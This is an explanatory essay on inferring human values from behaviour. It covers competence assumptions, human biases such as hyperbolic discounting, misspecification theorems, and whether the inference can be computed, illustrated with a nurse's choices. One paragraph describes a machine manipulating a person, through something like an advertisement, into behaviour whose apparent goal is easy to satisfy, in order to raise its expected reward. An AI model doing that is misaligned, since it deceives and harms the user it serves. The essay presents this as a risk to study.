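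A small numerical example, which is not Kosoy's, shows how far this reply works. Suppose the nurse receives 20 invitations in a year and accepts 16 of them. She could have answered them in 2^20 (1,048,576) ways, and we treat each as equally likely in the random draw. Describing a simple goal such as going out or staying in takes *k* bits.

| Interpretation | Ways of answering that do at least as well | Score in bits | Description length | Net |
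|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to go out | 6,196 | 7.40 | k | 7.40 − k |
| She wants exactly this sequence of answers | 1 | 20 | k + h + 12.24 | 7.76 − k − h |
| She wants to stay in | 1,047,225 | 0.002 | k | about −k |

The 6,196 ways in the first row are those with at least 16 acceptances. A description of the exact sequence can start with "accept", then give the number of exceptions and list which invitations they are. There are 4,845 ways to choose four exceptions among 20 invitations, so listing them takes log₂ 4,845 = 12.24 bits. Giving the number of exceptions takes *h* bits, where *h* is log₂ 21, or 4.39, if the language treats every number from 0 to 20 alike. Wanting to go out then leads by 4.04 bits, which makes it about 16 times as likely as wanting the exact sequence.

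The lead comes entirely from the bits needed to state the number of exceptions. In a language where "four exceptions" takes no extra bits, the exact sequence would score higher, though only by about 1.3 to 1. A longer record wouldn't make the result much less dependent on the language, because the net scores of the two interpretations rise almost equally as the record grows. If she accepts 800 of 1,000 invitations, wanting to go out leads by about 750 to 1 when the language uses the same number of bits for every possible number of exceptions. But if the language can state "one in five is an exception" in 3 bits, the lead stays at about 6 to 1, however many invitations she receives.

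Kosoy's later version, which uses program lengths, doesn't clearly single out one utility function here either. Like the nurse's weekly tickets, this record is weak evidence under any interpretation, because "always accept" is such a short program.

### Whether the measure gives a unique answer

Kosoy doesn't claim to have proved that the measure gives a unique answer, even for very capable agents. In the easiest case, the agent is perfectly rational and the investigator knows its starting beliefs. For this case, she conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, then near any possible history one function is a rescaled copy of the other, U₁ = αU₂ + β, with α positive.

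In the discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could slightly alter the utility function in situations far from those the ideal policy leads to. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was obviously false, because one can take any utility function and set it to zero after an action that the ideal policy never takes. She suggested several repairs, including letting utility depend only on what the agent observes and comparing the two functions only on the histories that the policy produces. But she thought the second of these might be too weak for a machine meant to do better than the person.

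Another reader then found a problem with the first repair. Suppose an agent sees a series of red and green lights and cares only about *k*, the number of green lights before the first red one. Its utility could be 1 − 2^(−k) or 1 − 3^(−k). Under natural assumptions about its beliefs, always pressing the same button is best under either function. But the functions rank some options differently. Suppose the agent must choose between exactly one green light and a gamble with a 60% chance of green lights forever and a 40% chance of none. Under the first function, one green light is worth 1/2, so the agent should take the gamble. Under the second, it is worth 2/3, so the agent should refuse. The reader admitted that this agent is too simple to get the infinite score that Kosoy expects of an ideal one, and had found no example of an agent that does. Some version of the conjecture may therefore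 still be true.

The agent's behaviour doesn't distinguish these functions because the gamble never arises in its world. As with the lotteries, a powerful machine could create the options that the evidence doesn't cover.

If the investigator doesn't know the agent's beliefs, more ambiguity is unavoidable, because someone who considers an outcome half as likely but twice as valuable can make all the same choices as the agent. Kosoy suggests recovering only the product of probability and utility. This may be enough for the machine she wants, which starts with the user's beliefs and then learns more about the world. When new evidence makes some possibilities more likely and others less, the machine can apply the same adjustments to the product without separating it into probability and utility. But the product would not be enough for a machine that replaced the user's starting beliefs with its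 own.

Kosoy also raises a more practical difficulty. She presumes that one can infer a utility function almost perfectly only as the agent's score approaches infinity, but in that limit the agent already acts optimally and a machine can't improve on it. At any finite score, errors in the inferred function may cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. To get around this, she considers giving the machine more ways to act and observe than the person has, or much faster hardware. Such a machine could help even an agent that already makes the best use of its own abilities.

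*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post that proposes a similar measure, expresses doubt that any utility function describes human decisions much more briefly than a list of the evolved habits that produce them. If that doubt is right, people's scores may be too low for the best interpretation to stand out clearly from its rivals.

### Competence as an assumption

Kosoy's measure lets us reject one conclusion that simplicity can't exclude. The nurse's answers to 80% of her invitations are right if she wants to go out and wrong if she wants to stay in. Both accounts predict her answers equally well, and neither takes noticeably longer to describe, but the measure makes the first about 169 times as likely as the second.

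The evidence fits both accounts equally well. The odds favour the first because the measure gives an interpretation more weight when it makes the agent look more competent. The prediction-based measure of MacDermott and colleagues takes into account low amounts of a goal as well as high ones. A policy that leads to little going out also leads to a lot of staying in, so the two goals get the same score.

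We could say that competence is part of what it means to want something. In the discussion under Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, one reader imagined being told that one business owner was trying to make a profit and another was trying to make a loss but reliably failing. The reader wouldn't expect to be able to tell which was which, and doubted that there was any real difference between them. Another participant would conclude that the story was false, since people generally pursue what they want. The first reader seems to treat competence as part of the definition of wanting, which applies to any agent, while the second treats it as a belief about people, which could be wrong about a particular person or an alien species.

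The assumption is easy to accept for a person's life as a whole but riskier for the parts in which people regularly undermine their own goals. Suppose one of the nurse's colleagues wants company but is so shy that he declines 16 of 20 invitations. By the simple count, he is 169 times as likely to want to be alone as to want company. A third hypothesis is that he wants company but believes everyone will laugh at him. This explains his refusals as well as a love of solitude does, but the added belief takes more bits to describe. His friends may still know that this longer explanation is the correct one.

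Kosoy has therefore shown that a definition can use behaviour alone and still reject the absurd pairs. Her result is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's claim that inference requires an assumption beyond simplicity, because her definition contains one.

### Stating the assumptions openly

Mindermann and Armstrong call these extra premises *normative assumptions*. They concern which values are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no observation can supply them. Mindermann and Armstrong compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts alone. They don't consider it hopeless, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. People must therefore share some assumptions, and researchers could try to identify the smallest set that a machine would need. A participant in the discussion under Shah's post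 suggested that people get their assumptions by using their own minds to simulate others'. This would explain why they find it harder to work out the goals of people whose brains work very differently.

One assumption Shah mentions is that regret is bad, where regret is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward they got. A machine that assumed people have little regret would reject the account in which the nurse always chooses the worst action, and the reversed version of any reasonable account in which she does fairly well. But it would favour the account in which she never makes a mistake, since her regret is then zero. The machine's assumptions therefore need to allow for some regret and specify where it is likely to occur.

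Another possibility is to assume that what people say about their values mostly agrees with what they do. The nurse's explanation of her tickets would then count as evidence, but the machine would need a rule for cases where her words and actions conflict. In 2018, Shah was optimistic about the idea but knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts.

A machine can't avoid the choice by remaining uncertain about her values. Once it has all the evidence, it will maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives equal weight to a reward function and its opposite, the average is zero for every action and the machine has no reason to prefer one action to another. If the weights are unequal, it will act on the function with more weight, which its normative assumptions determine.

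Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose the nurse sees a manipulative advertisement and buys ten tickets. Her purchase fits the conclusion that she is always rational and her values now favour ten tickets, but it also fits the conclusion that her values have not changed and the advertisement made her act against them. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that a machine may have a reason to prefer the first conclusion even if it assigns that conclusion a very low probability. If the machine can choose which new behaviour to induce, it can raise its expected total reward by picking one whose apparent goal is extremely easy to satisfy.

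### Looking inside the person

The evidence could go beyond behaviour. In 2016 Kosoy wanted her procedure to be able to use an agent's source code, and in 2023 she wrote that the policy in her plan would include more than outward behaviour. She suspects that a future version of her measure would treat parts of a person's mental life as inputs and outputs. The nurse's private thoughts about the odds could then be evidence of what the nurse values.

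Mindermann and Armstrong give an example of how such evidence could distinguish opposite values. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he will because he is betting so confidently. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either one could lead her to match the bet.

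If Alice were a program, we could read her code to find out which goal she has. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet when that chance is above one half, that is evidence that she wants money. If it instead estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet when that chance is *below* one half, that is evidence that she wants Bob to win.

But this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. In the second version, a number labelled "chance of winning" falls when Bob looks confident. If the label should have been "chance of losing", the same code describes an Alice who wants money and thinks Bob is bluffing. A brain has no labels, but investigators could record the corresponding signal over many hands and check whether it is high when Alice is about to win or when she is about to lose. If it is usually high before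 she wins, they would probably call it her estimate of winning. That conclusion again assumes competence, in this case that her beliefs about poker are mostly right.

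## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

An investigator who has chosen normative assumptions still has to build them into a planner, and any planner will be at least slightly wrong about people. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed planner and the one that produced the behaviour. Kosoy hopes to approximate human values reasonably well, and whether that is possible depends on how much misspecification distorts the inferred values.

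### A walk past the doughnut shop

Suppose the nurse leaves work to eat at a vegetarian café six minutes away. After four minutes she passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the same shop is only three minutes from her work, in a different direction.

An investigator who assumes that she plans perfectly can't explain this walk, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she had wanted a doughnut and kept walking if she had wanted the café. So the investigator allows for occasional random mistakes. If she ends up with doughnuts on most evenings, the best explanation is then that she prefers doughnuts and goes to the café by mistake. A machine that accepts this conclusion will get her doughnuts after work.

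She may instead have given in to temptation. Psychologists often model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* minutes away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. In this example, *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to her, and a meal at the café is worth 24.

| Where she is | Doughnut at the nearer branch | Doughnut on the way | Meal at the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving work | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 | 24/7 = 3.4 |
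| At the shop door | far behind her | 10 | 24/3 = 8.0 |

She sets off for the café because the meal's discounted value is 3.4 and the doughnut's is 2.5. She changes her mind at the door of the doughnut shop because the doughnut's value is now 10 and the meal's is 8. She would behave the same way if the meal's undiscounted value were anywhere between 17.5 and 30. On this account, the café is clearly worth more to her than the doughnut, and a helpful machine would suggest a route that avoids the shop.

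The two planners therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The example also fits poorly with Kosoy's 2016 model, which treats a mistake as a reasonable choice based on a false belief. The nurse may have been wrong at the start about what she would do later, but at the door she knows what both meals are like and how far away the café is. Under Kosoy's model, either she has some false belief about doughnuts at that moment, or the doughnut is what she values.

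### Inference when the bias is in the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers values from walks like this one. Their simulated agent moves around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. It chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to e^(α·EU(a)), where EU is expected utility and α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. For an agent in situation *s*, looking *d* steps ahead,

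EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where the average runs over the situations *s′* and later actions *a′* that the agent expects.

Agents with the same values can behave differently because they predict their own later choices differently. A naive agent assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it does now, so it takes the short route and gives in. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in. If the nurse were sophisticated, she would know that the short route leads to a doughnut worth 2.0 to her now. She would instead take an eight-minute detour that passes no doughnut shop, because it leads to a meal worth 24/9, or about 2.7, which is more than either the doughnut or the nearer branch, worth 2.5.

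To infer values, the program considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, strengths of discounting, amounts of random error, and types of planning (naive, sophisticated or undiscounted). It starts by treating every value of each quantity, within set limits, as equally likely. It then gives more weight to the combinations that better predict the observed walk.

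In one case, the agent ate doughnuts on two of three walks and took a long detour to the café on the other. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%, plus or minus 5 points. This figure rose when Evans and his co-authors assumed from the outset that large random errors were less likely. A version of the program that did not model temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random error.

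Fifty people saw the same three walks, and 54% of them thought that the agent preferred the café. The margin of 7 points means that an even split is plausible, so this is weak evidence for a majority, but it does suggest that many people don't infer preferences just by counting meals. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the agent walk efficiently to the café on two occasions, then rated four explanations for a new walk. Depending on the walk, they gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the agent had given in to temptation or that it had avoided temptation.

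Without that background, the 71 people who wrote their own explanations often suggested that the agent didn't know the nearer branch was open, or had hoped to eat at the noodle shop and found it closed. The program also rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation in this case. Its three best explanations for each walk were the same as people's.

The experiments show that a program can interpret simple scenes much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct, since the walker was invented. Evans and his co-authors say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority. The program also started with the right kind of bias among its options, but a real investigator doesn't know which biases to include. In slides for a talk on this work, Evans and colleagues stress that ignoring biases leads to mistakes even in simple, everyday situations.

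A bias can help the investigator infer a person's values if the investigator knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with a dangerous hole near two possible rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one they want. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals their preference. But the paper's experiments also confirm that assuming the wrong bias can lead to large errors in the inferred values.

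### Learning the bias from data

If nobody can list all human biases, a machine might learn them from examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this with simulated people walking through mazes. Each maze was 14 by 14 squares, and seven of the squares carried a reward or penalty. Of the twelve kinds of walker, one was perfectly rational, two discounted future rewards hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the risk of slipping off course. The other six behaved like these but also made random errors.

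Shah and his co-authors trained a neural network to imitate a walker's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the walker had. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other version, no rewards were known, so they first trained the network to plan like a rational walker and then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. For comparison, they trained networks that modeled the walker as a perfect planner or as one that makes random errors. The score is the reward a machine earns by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

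| Walker | Assumes perfect planning | Assumes random errors | Learns bias, some rewards known | Learns bias, no rewards known | Exact rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Looks only a few steps ahead | 83 | 77 | 81 | 83 | 88 |
| Rational with random errors | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Naive hyperbolic with random errors | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
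| Average of all twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

On average, learning the bias did better than either fixed assumption. Shah and his co-authors were still disappointed, because a neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact planner for the perfectly rational walker, the score rose to 98. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

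Their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner did very well with most walkers who made no random errors, including the biased ones. But it scored only 9 with two of the six noisy walkers and about 48 with two more, so its average across all twelve was well below that of either learning method. In these mazes, ignoring random errors did far more harm than ignoring temptation, perhaps partly because a naive walker usually still ends up at a good reward, and a machine that has located the best reward can do nearly as well as possible.

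The experiment also supports Christiano's warning about choosing models by how well they predict. When Shah and his co-authors skipped the initial training on rational behaviour, the learned planner and rewards predicted 72% of the rational walker's moves in mazes with new walls, more than any other method. But a machine that pursued those rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because many squares have several equally good moves, yet a machine that pursued the rewards inferred with it earned 98% of the maximum.

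Both learning methods also needed an assumption from outside the data. One required the walker's goals to be known in thousands of mazes, and the other required assuming that the walker was close to rational. Both relied on the walker planning the same way in every maze, but the nurse may plan medication rounds quite differently from lottery ticket purchases.

### How small errors become large ones

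The walkers in these mazes had large biases, but even a small error in an investigator's model of the planner can cause a large error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and then describe conditions under which a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values.

In one example of failure, a person turns a dial to any setting between 0 and 1, and the investigator wants to know which setting they like best. The investigator assumes that people choose settings near their favourite more often. Real people do too, except that those whose favourite is close to 0 are strongly drawn to one extremely narrow band of settings near 1. The band is so narrow that they hardly ever land in it, so the investigator's model of how people choose is almost identical to the true one.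 But if the only observation is a setting inside the band, the investigator concludes that the person likes high settings when their favourite is actually close to 0.

Hong and his co-authors prove that the same trick works for any set of observations when actions can vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred values can be more than half its maximum, however close the two planners are. The proof puts the person's quirks at exactly the actions the investigator saw, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

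For more natural cases they prove a guarantee. Let θ be the numbers that describe the true reward function and θ̃ the investigator's estimate. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

The divergence between the two planners, *D*, measures how much worse the assumed planner predicts the person's actions than the true one does, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant *c* measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the person's values. If *c* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, making the bound on the error itself ten times smaller requires making *D* a hundred times smaller.

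The guarantee requires both planners to be strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less popular as some reward rises, it can't become popular again at even higher rewards. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and his colleagues found a violation in a grid of only nine squares, where going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee when the condition fails could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

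They also work out what the guarantee implies for someone who undervalues the future. In one of their grids, the walker has five possible actions and a top reward of 3, and a reward one step later is worth 98% of the same reward now. If the investigator assumes 97%, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500, which guarantees nothing because the unknown reward only ranges from 1 to 4.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this formula. In three small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the inferred rewards got steadily better as the assumed planner approached the true one. This held for walkers in the grids who underestimated the risk of slipping or undervalued the future, and for Lunar Lander players who misjudged their engines or were still learning the game. They also recorded ten human players, who tended to crash because they didn't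 allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The more closely the assumed planner resembled this program, the more accurately the inference located the landing pad the players were aiming for.

In all these experiments, though, the investigator had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. With a single unknown, an error in the planner can produce a strange answer in only a few ways, but a utility function for a whole life contains many more unknowns.

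### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the general case, in which a reward function can give any number to any step. They write *f* for the planner an investigator assumes, *g* for the true planner and *R* for the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the investigator ends up with some reward function R̃ for which

f(R̃) = g(R).

This means that the assumed planner with the inferred values behaves exactly as the real person does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine how far R̃ can then be from *R* for the standard planners.

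| What the investigator gets wrong | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|
| How often a noisy planner makes random errors, when the form of the noise is right | The inferred values rank all policies correctly |
| The form of the noise, when the best actions are still the most likely ones | The best policies are the same, but the others may be in the wrong order |
| Assuming a perfect planner when the person isn't one | Nothing |
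| How heavily the person discounts the future | Nothing |
| How the person's actions lead to results | Nothing |

The second row applies to Boltzmann rationality, the model in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. Simple models can work here because the exact pattern of random errors doesn't matter if the person chooses the best action most often. This guarantee doesn't cover cases of temptation like that of the nurse at the shop door, who chooses the doughnut most often when the café is better.

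Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are exact opposites. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they regard as very large. The same is true of an arbitrarily small error about how actions lead to results. The discount rate result overturned what they had presumed in 2022, that a slightly wrong rate would lead to only slightly wrong values.

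A slightly wrong discount rate can lead to an absurd result, as the nurse's deposit for a house shows. The 9 extra points for completing it and the loss of 1 point for each later month she keeps it cancel out if a reward next month counts for 90% of the same reward today. If the true figure is 91%, the losses add up to 10.1, and keeping the deposit forever leaves her 1.1 points worse off. If the gain and the losses are both 1,000 times larger, they still cancel out at 90%, but at 91% keeping the deposit forever leaves her about 1,100 points worse off, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. An investigator who assumes 90% has no evidence against this larger version of her values.

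Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can have a similar effect. Consider a person who barely prefers tea to coffee and picks tea 50.1% of the time. An investigator who estimates 49.9% will conclude that the person prefers coffee, and it could take about a million cups to tell the difference. This failure is less worrying than the one with the deposit, because a person who hardly cares loses little by getting the wrong drink. Their measure compares only the rankings, so it doesn't reflect how much is at stake.

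These theorems concern what an investigator can guarantee in the worst case, when any reward function is possible and the method may return any one that fits. A method that searches only simple functions would probably never return the 1,000-fold additions to the nurse's deposit. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates could avoid some of their negative results. For example, a wrong discount rate does no harm if only a single step in the environment carries any reward. But the investigator has to be sure that the restricted set still includes the true values.

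This also explains much of the disagreement with Hong's more hopeful theorem, which assumes that a unique set of values fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward creates a large distance but doesn't change what the person wants, while a very faint preference is close to its exact opposite.

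Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring these results into one framework, alongside earlier work on more realistic planners. They think nobody will ever have a planner completely free of misspecification, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. For example, estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, and many psychologists think people don't discount at a constant rate at all. As of the 2024 papers, it was still an open question whether a slightly wrong *hyperbolic* rate does the same damage.

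### Planners that run out of time or are still learning

A theory of bounded agents may model human error better than random noise does. In the usual noisy model, the chance of an error depends only on how much worse the wrong option is. A chess player would then be as likely to miss a trap eight moves deep as an equally harmful trap one move deep. But a player with limited time to think will miss the deeper trap far more often.

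*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) builds this difference into the planner. It assumes people plan with a procedure that improves its answer step by step, and that each person stops after some number of steps. The method infers that number, the person's computing budget, together with their goal. It was tested on inferring destinations from routes, inferring intended meanings from what people said, and predicting the next move in chess games between people. It matched or outperformed the noisy model on all three tasks, and the inferred budgets correlated with measures such as player skill and task difficulty.

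Of these experiments, this one is closest to Kosoy's idea that mistakes come from not having had time to work something out. It suggests that modelling limited computation is feasible and sometimes helps. But predicting chess moves well doesn't establish that the inferred goals are right, as Shah's mazes showed. Limited computation also doesn't explain why the nurse stops for a doughnut when she knows exactly what she is giving up.

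People also get better with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person is nearly optimal from the start. It studies an observer who watches someone learn and tries to infer the rewards that person is learning to pursue. In one version, the learner has "no regret", meaning that the average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting shrinks to zero over time. In the other, the learner's behaviour approaches that of the noisy planner described above. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and proves that none are possible for others.

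This usefully extends the earlier results, since the observer no longer has to treat a beginner's errors as preferences, but it still requires the learner to become competent eventually. The nurse can learn almost nothing from her lottery. Even if her chance of winning really were 1 in 100,000, as she believes, she would have a 99.5% probability of losing every week for ten years, so a decade of losing tickets gives her almost no reason to revise her estimate.

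### Choosing better evidence

An investigator can look for choices that temptation hardly affects instead of perfecting the model of temptation. Suppose somebody asks the nurse at breakfast to order her supper for that evening, 600 minutes before she leaves work. Under the hyperbolic formula, the doughnut on her route is then worth 10/605 to her and the café meal 24/607. The doughnut looks better to her at the shop door, but at breakfast the meal looks 2.39 times as good as the doughnut, almost exactly the true ratio of 2.4.

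An investigator who can ask her at breakfast also hardly needs to know *k*, the strength of her discounting. If *k* were 0.5 or 2 instead of 1, the ratio would still be about 2.39, and she would order the meal at breakfast even if it were worth only 11. With only the evening walks, the investigator would need to know *k* fairly well to work out what the meal is worth.

Someone still has to decide that the answer at breakfast counts for more than the choice at the door. The hyperbolic model includes that decision as an unstated assumption, because it equates what a person values with utility *before* discounting. Bernheim and Rangel's analyst, who thinks people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, would give more weight to the choice at the door. The nurse can help by saying which of her choices she regrets, although people can regret things for bad reasons.

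Cases where the investigator already knows what a person wants are also valuable because they can show how that person plans. Shah's first method used such cases to learn how a walker plans. For people, they might include games with stated rules, or tasks where an employer pays for a measurable result. The nurse surely wants her patients to get the right dose, so her dosing errors are evidence of how she plans under pressure. But people may not make the same kinds of errors in other parts of their lives.

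Skalse and Abate also recommend combining behaviour with other sources of data and examining an inferred reward function carefully before using it. Combining sources helps most when their errors differ. The nurse's walks overstate how much she likes doughnuts, and her questionnaire answers may overstate how much she likes vegetables. If the café ranks first in both, the result is less likely to be due to an error in either model.

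### How much error a machine can tolerate

Whether the remaining error matters depends on what the machine does with the inferred value function. In the 2016 exchange, Taylor argued that learning people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, is brittle because the machine then optimises the inferred function without limit. It looks for whatever scores highest, which may be something the person would hate but the function rewards by mistake.

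Some errors do little harm even when a machine optimises for the mistaken values. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of resources between the nurse's savings *s* and her free evenings *e*. She needs both, so her true utility is √(s·e). She starts with 10 units of each, for a utility of 10. The best division is 50 and 50, for a utility of 50. If the machine gives savings slightly too much weight and maximises s^0.55 · e^0.45 instead, she gets 55 and 45, and her utility is 49.7, about half a percent below the best possible.

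If the inferred function omits free evenings, the machine puts all 100 units into savings. This leaves her with no free evenings and reduces her utility to zero, lower than before the machine arrived. Giving the machine more resources wouldn't help her. Kosoy's request for a reasonable approximation is therefore sensible for small errors like the slightly wrong exponents, but Taylor's worry applies to omissions and reversed preferences. The doughnut example and the nurse's deposit show that misspecification can produce reversals as well as small distortions.

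Christiano's answer was to build an act-based system, one guided by its user's short-term preferences. He argued that such a system needs only a rough model of people. It has to know what the nurse would want it to do today, not how many free evenings she would give up for a bigger kitchen. A rough model is enough to predict that she wouldn't want it to empty her bank account, deceive her or stop her from switching it off. If it misjudges a smaller matter, she can tell it so and it can act differently tomorrow.

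This makes many errors recoverable and avoids optimising a fixed estimate of her values. But such a system also acts on its user's mistakes. It buys the nurse a ticket when she wants one on Friday, and orders her a doughnut when she wants one at the shop door. A very capable assistant might carry out such wishes more thoroughly than she could, for example by finding a way for her to buy a thousand tickets on credit.

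A supporter of act-based systems can answer that the nurse also wants to know when she is making a mistake, so a good assistant would show her the odds before buying the ticket and let her decide. This works well for mistakes that she would recognise once she had the facts. With temptation, her preferences at breakfast and at the door conflict, and both are short-term, so the designers again have to choose between them. Act-based systems therefore need less knowledge of human error, but they still need some.

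Act-based systems also give up some of the potential benefit of the direct route. A machine with an accurate utility function could pursue the nurse's interests in ways she would never think to approve. An act-based system can suggest such plans, but the value of its advice is limited by her ability to judge it.

### The work that robust inference still needs

Researchers could not work out how people discount the future or give in to temptation from a definition of what bounded agents value alone. To infer human values robustly enough for a machine to maximise them, they would also have to do at least the following.

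- They would have to find out which systematic errors people make and in what circumstances. Evans's program could recover a preference for the café only because temptation was among the explanations it considered.
- They would have to measure people's discounting and their beliefs about the world separately, or find methods that don't depend on them. Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a general guarantee when either is even slightly wrong.
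- They would have to restrict the possible reward functions enough to exclude absurd ones like the inflated points for the nurse's deposit, without excluding the true one. Hong's guarantee assumes this problem away.
- They would have to collect evidence from cases where they already know what people want, and check how far the errors found there carry over to the rest of life. Shah's learned planners relied on such cases or on an assumption that people are nearly rational.
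- They would need a test of inferred values other than how well they predict behaviour, since the best predictor in Shah's mazes earned 3% of the possible reward.
- They would have to limit what a machine does with an estimate that may have left something out, or make sure that people can correct it in time.

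## Whether the inference can be computed and trained

Even if researchers had a definition of values, a good account of human error and plenty of evidence, a computer would still have to infer the utility function from the evidence in a reasonable time. Kosoy's formula doesn't provide a way to do this, because it depends on description lengths, which no algorithm can compute in general. In 2016 she proposed having a machine learn the inference from examples.

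### Learning from invented agents

The designers would proceed as follows.

1. Pick a utility function at random, using some rule for how likely each one is.
2. Build an agent that pursues it, and a world for the agent to live in.
3. Run the agent and record what an outside observer would see.
4. Do this many times, and train a program to work out the utility function from the recording.
5. Give the trained program observations of people.

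The designers know the right answer in every example, because they picked the utility function before the agent acted. The invented agents therefore provide the feedback that Taylor found missing for real people. The designers still need the definition of values in the second step, to check that the agent actually pursues the utility function they picked.

Suppose half of the invented agents used to train such a program enjoy the excitement of a lottery ticket and buy one every Friday. The other half want money and buy tickets only if they overrate their chances, which one in ten of them does. Of every 55 agents that buy tickets, 50 enjoy the excitement, so a well-trained program given the nurse's purchases will assign a 91% probability to her enjoying it too. If nine in ten of the money-seeking agents overrated their chances, the probability would be 50 in 95, or 53%, even though the nurse's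 behaviour is the same. The choice of agents to invent therefore has the same effect as the normative assumptions of Mindermann and Armstrong, and training doesn't make that choice easier.

Christiano pointed out that a successful machine should use information about the world around people to understand them, and he didn't expect the invented examples to teach it to do that. Kosoy suggested sampling each agent together with an environment to which it is partly adapted, and showing the program both.

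### Problems that are easy to generate and hard to solve

Kosoy's confidence in this plan came from a theory of the best estimates that a computer can make in limited time. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) introduces the theory with a bet about a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers you ten to one that the number isn't prime. You can't test it in your head, but you may know that about 6% of numbers that size are prime, and you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one. That raises the chance to between a fifth and a quarter, so the bet is worth taking. You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099. The digits gave you enough information to work that out, but you didn't have time to do the calculation.

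An optimal predictor makes the best estimates of this kind. Let *f(x)* be the true answer to a question *x*, and let *P* be a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. *P* is an optimal predictor if, for every rival program *Q* with the same kind of limit,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε,

where ε shrinks towards zero as the questions get larger. Kosoy proves that these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, for example, about 22% of the statements to which an optimal predictor gives a probability of 22% are true. Any two optimal predictors for the same problem also give nearly the same answers on average.

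Even the best possible estimate can be useless. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Suppose someone picks a secret string of bits *y*, applies a one-way function to get *x*, then shows you *x* and asks about one bit of *y*. Cryptographers can choose the question so that no fast program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. An optimal predictor can then give a probability of one half every time.

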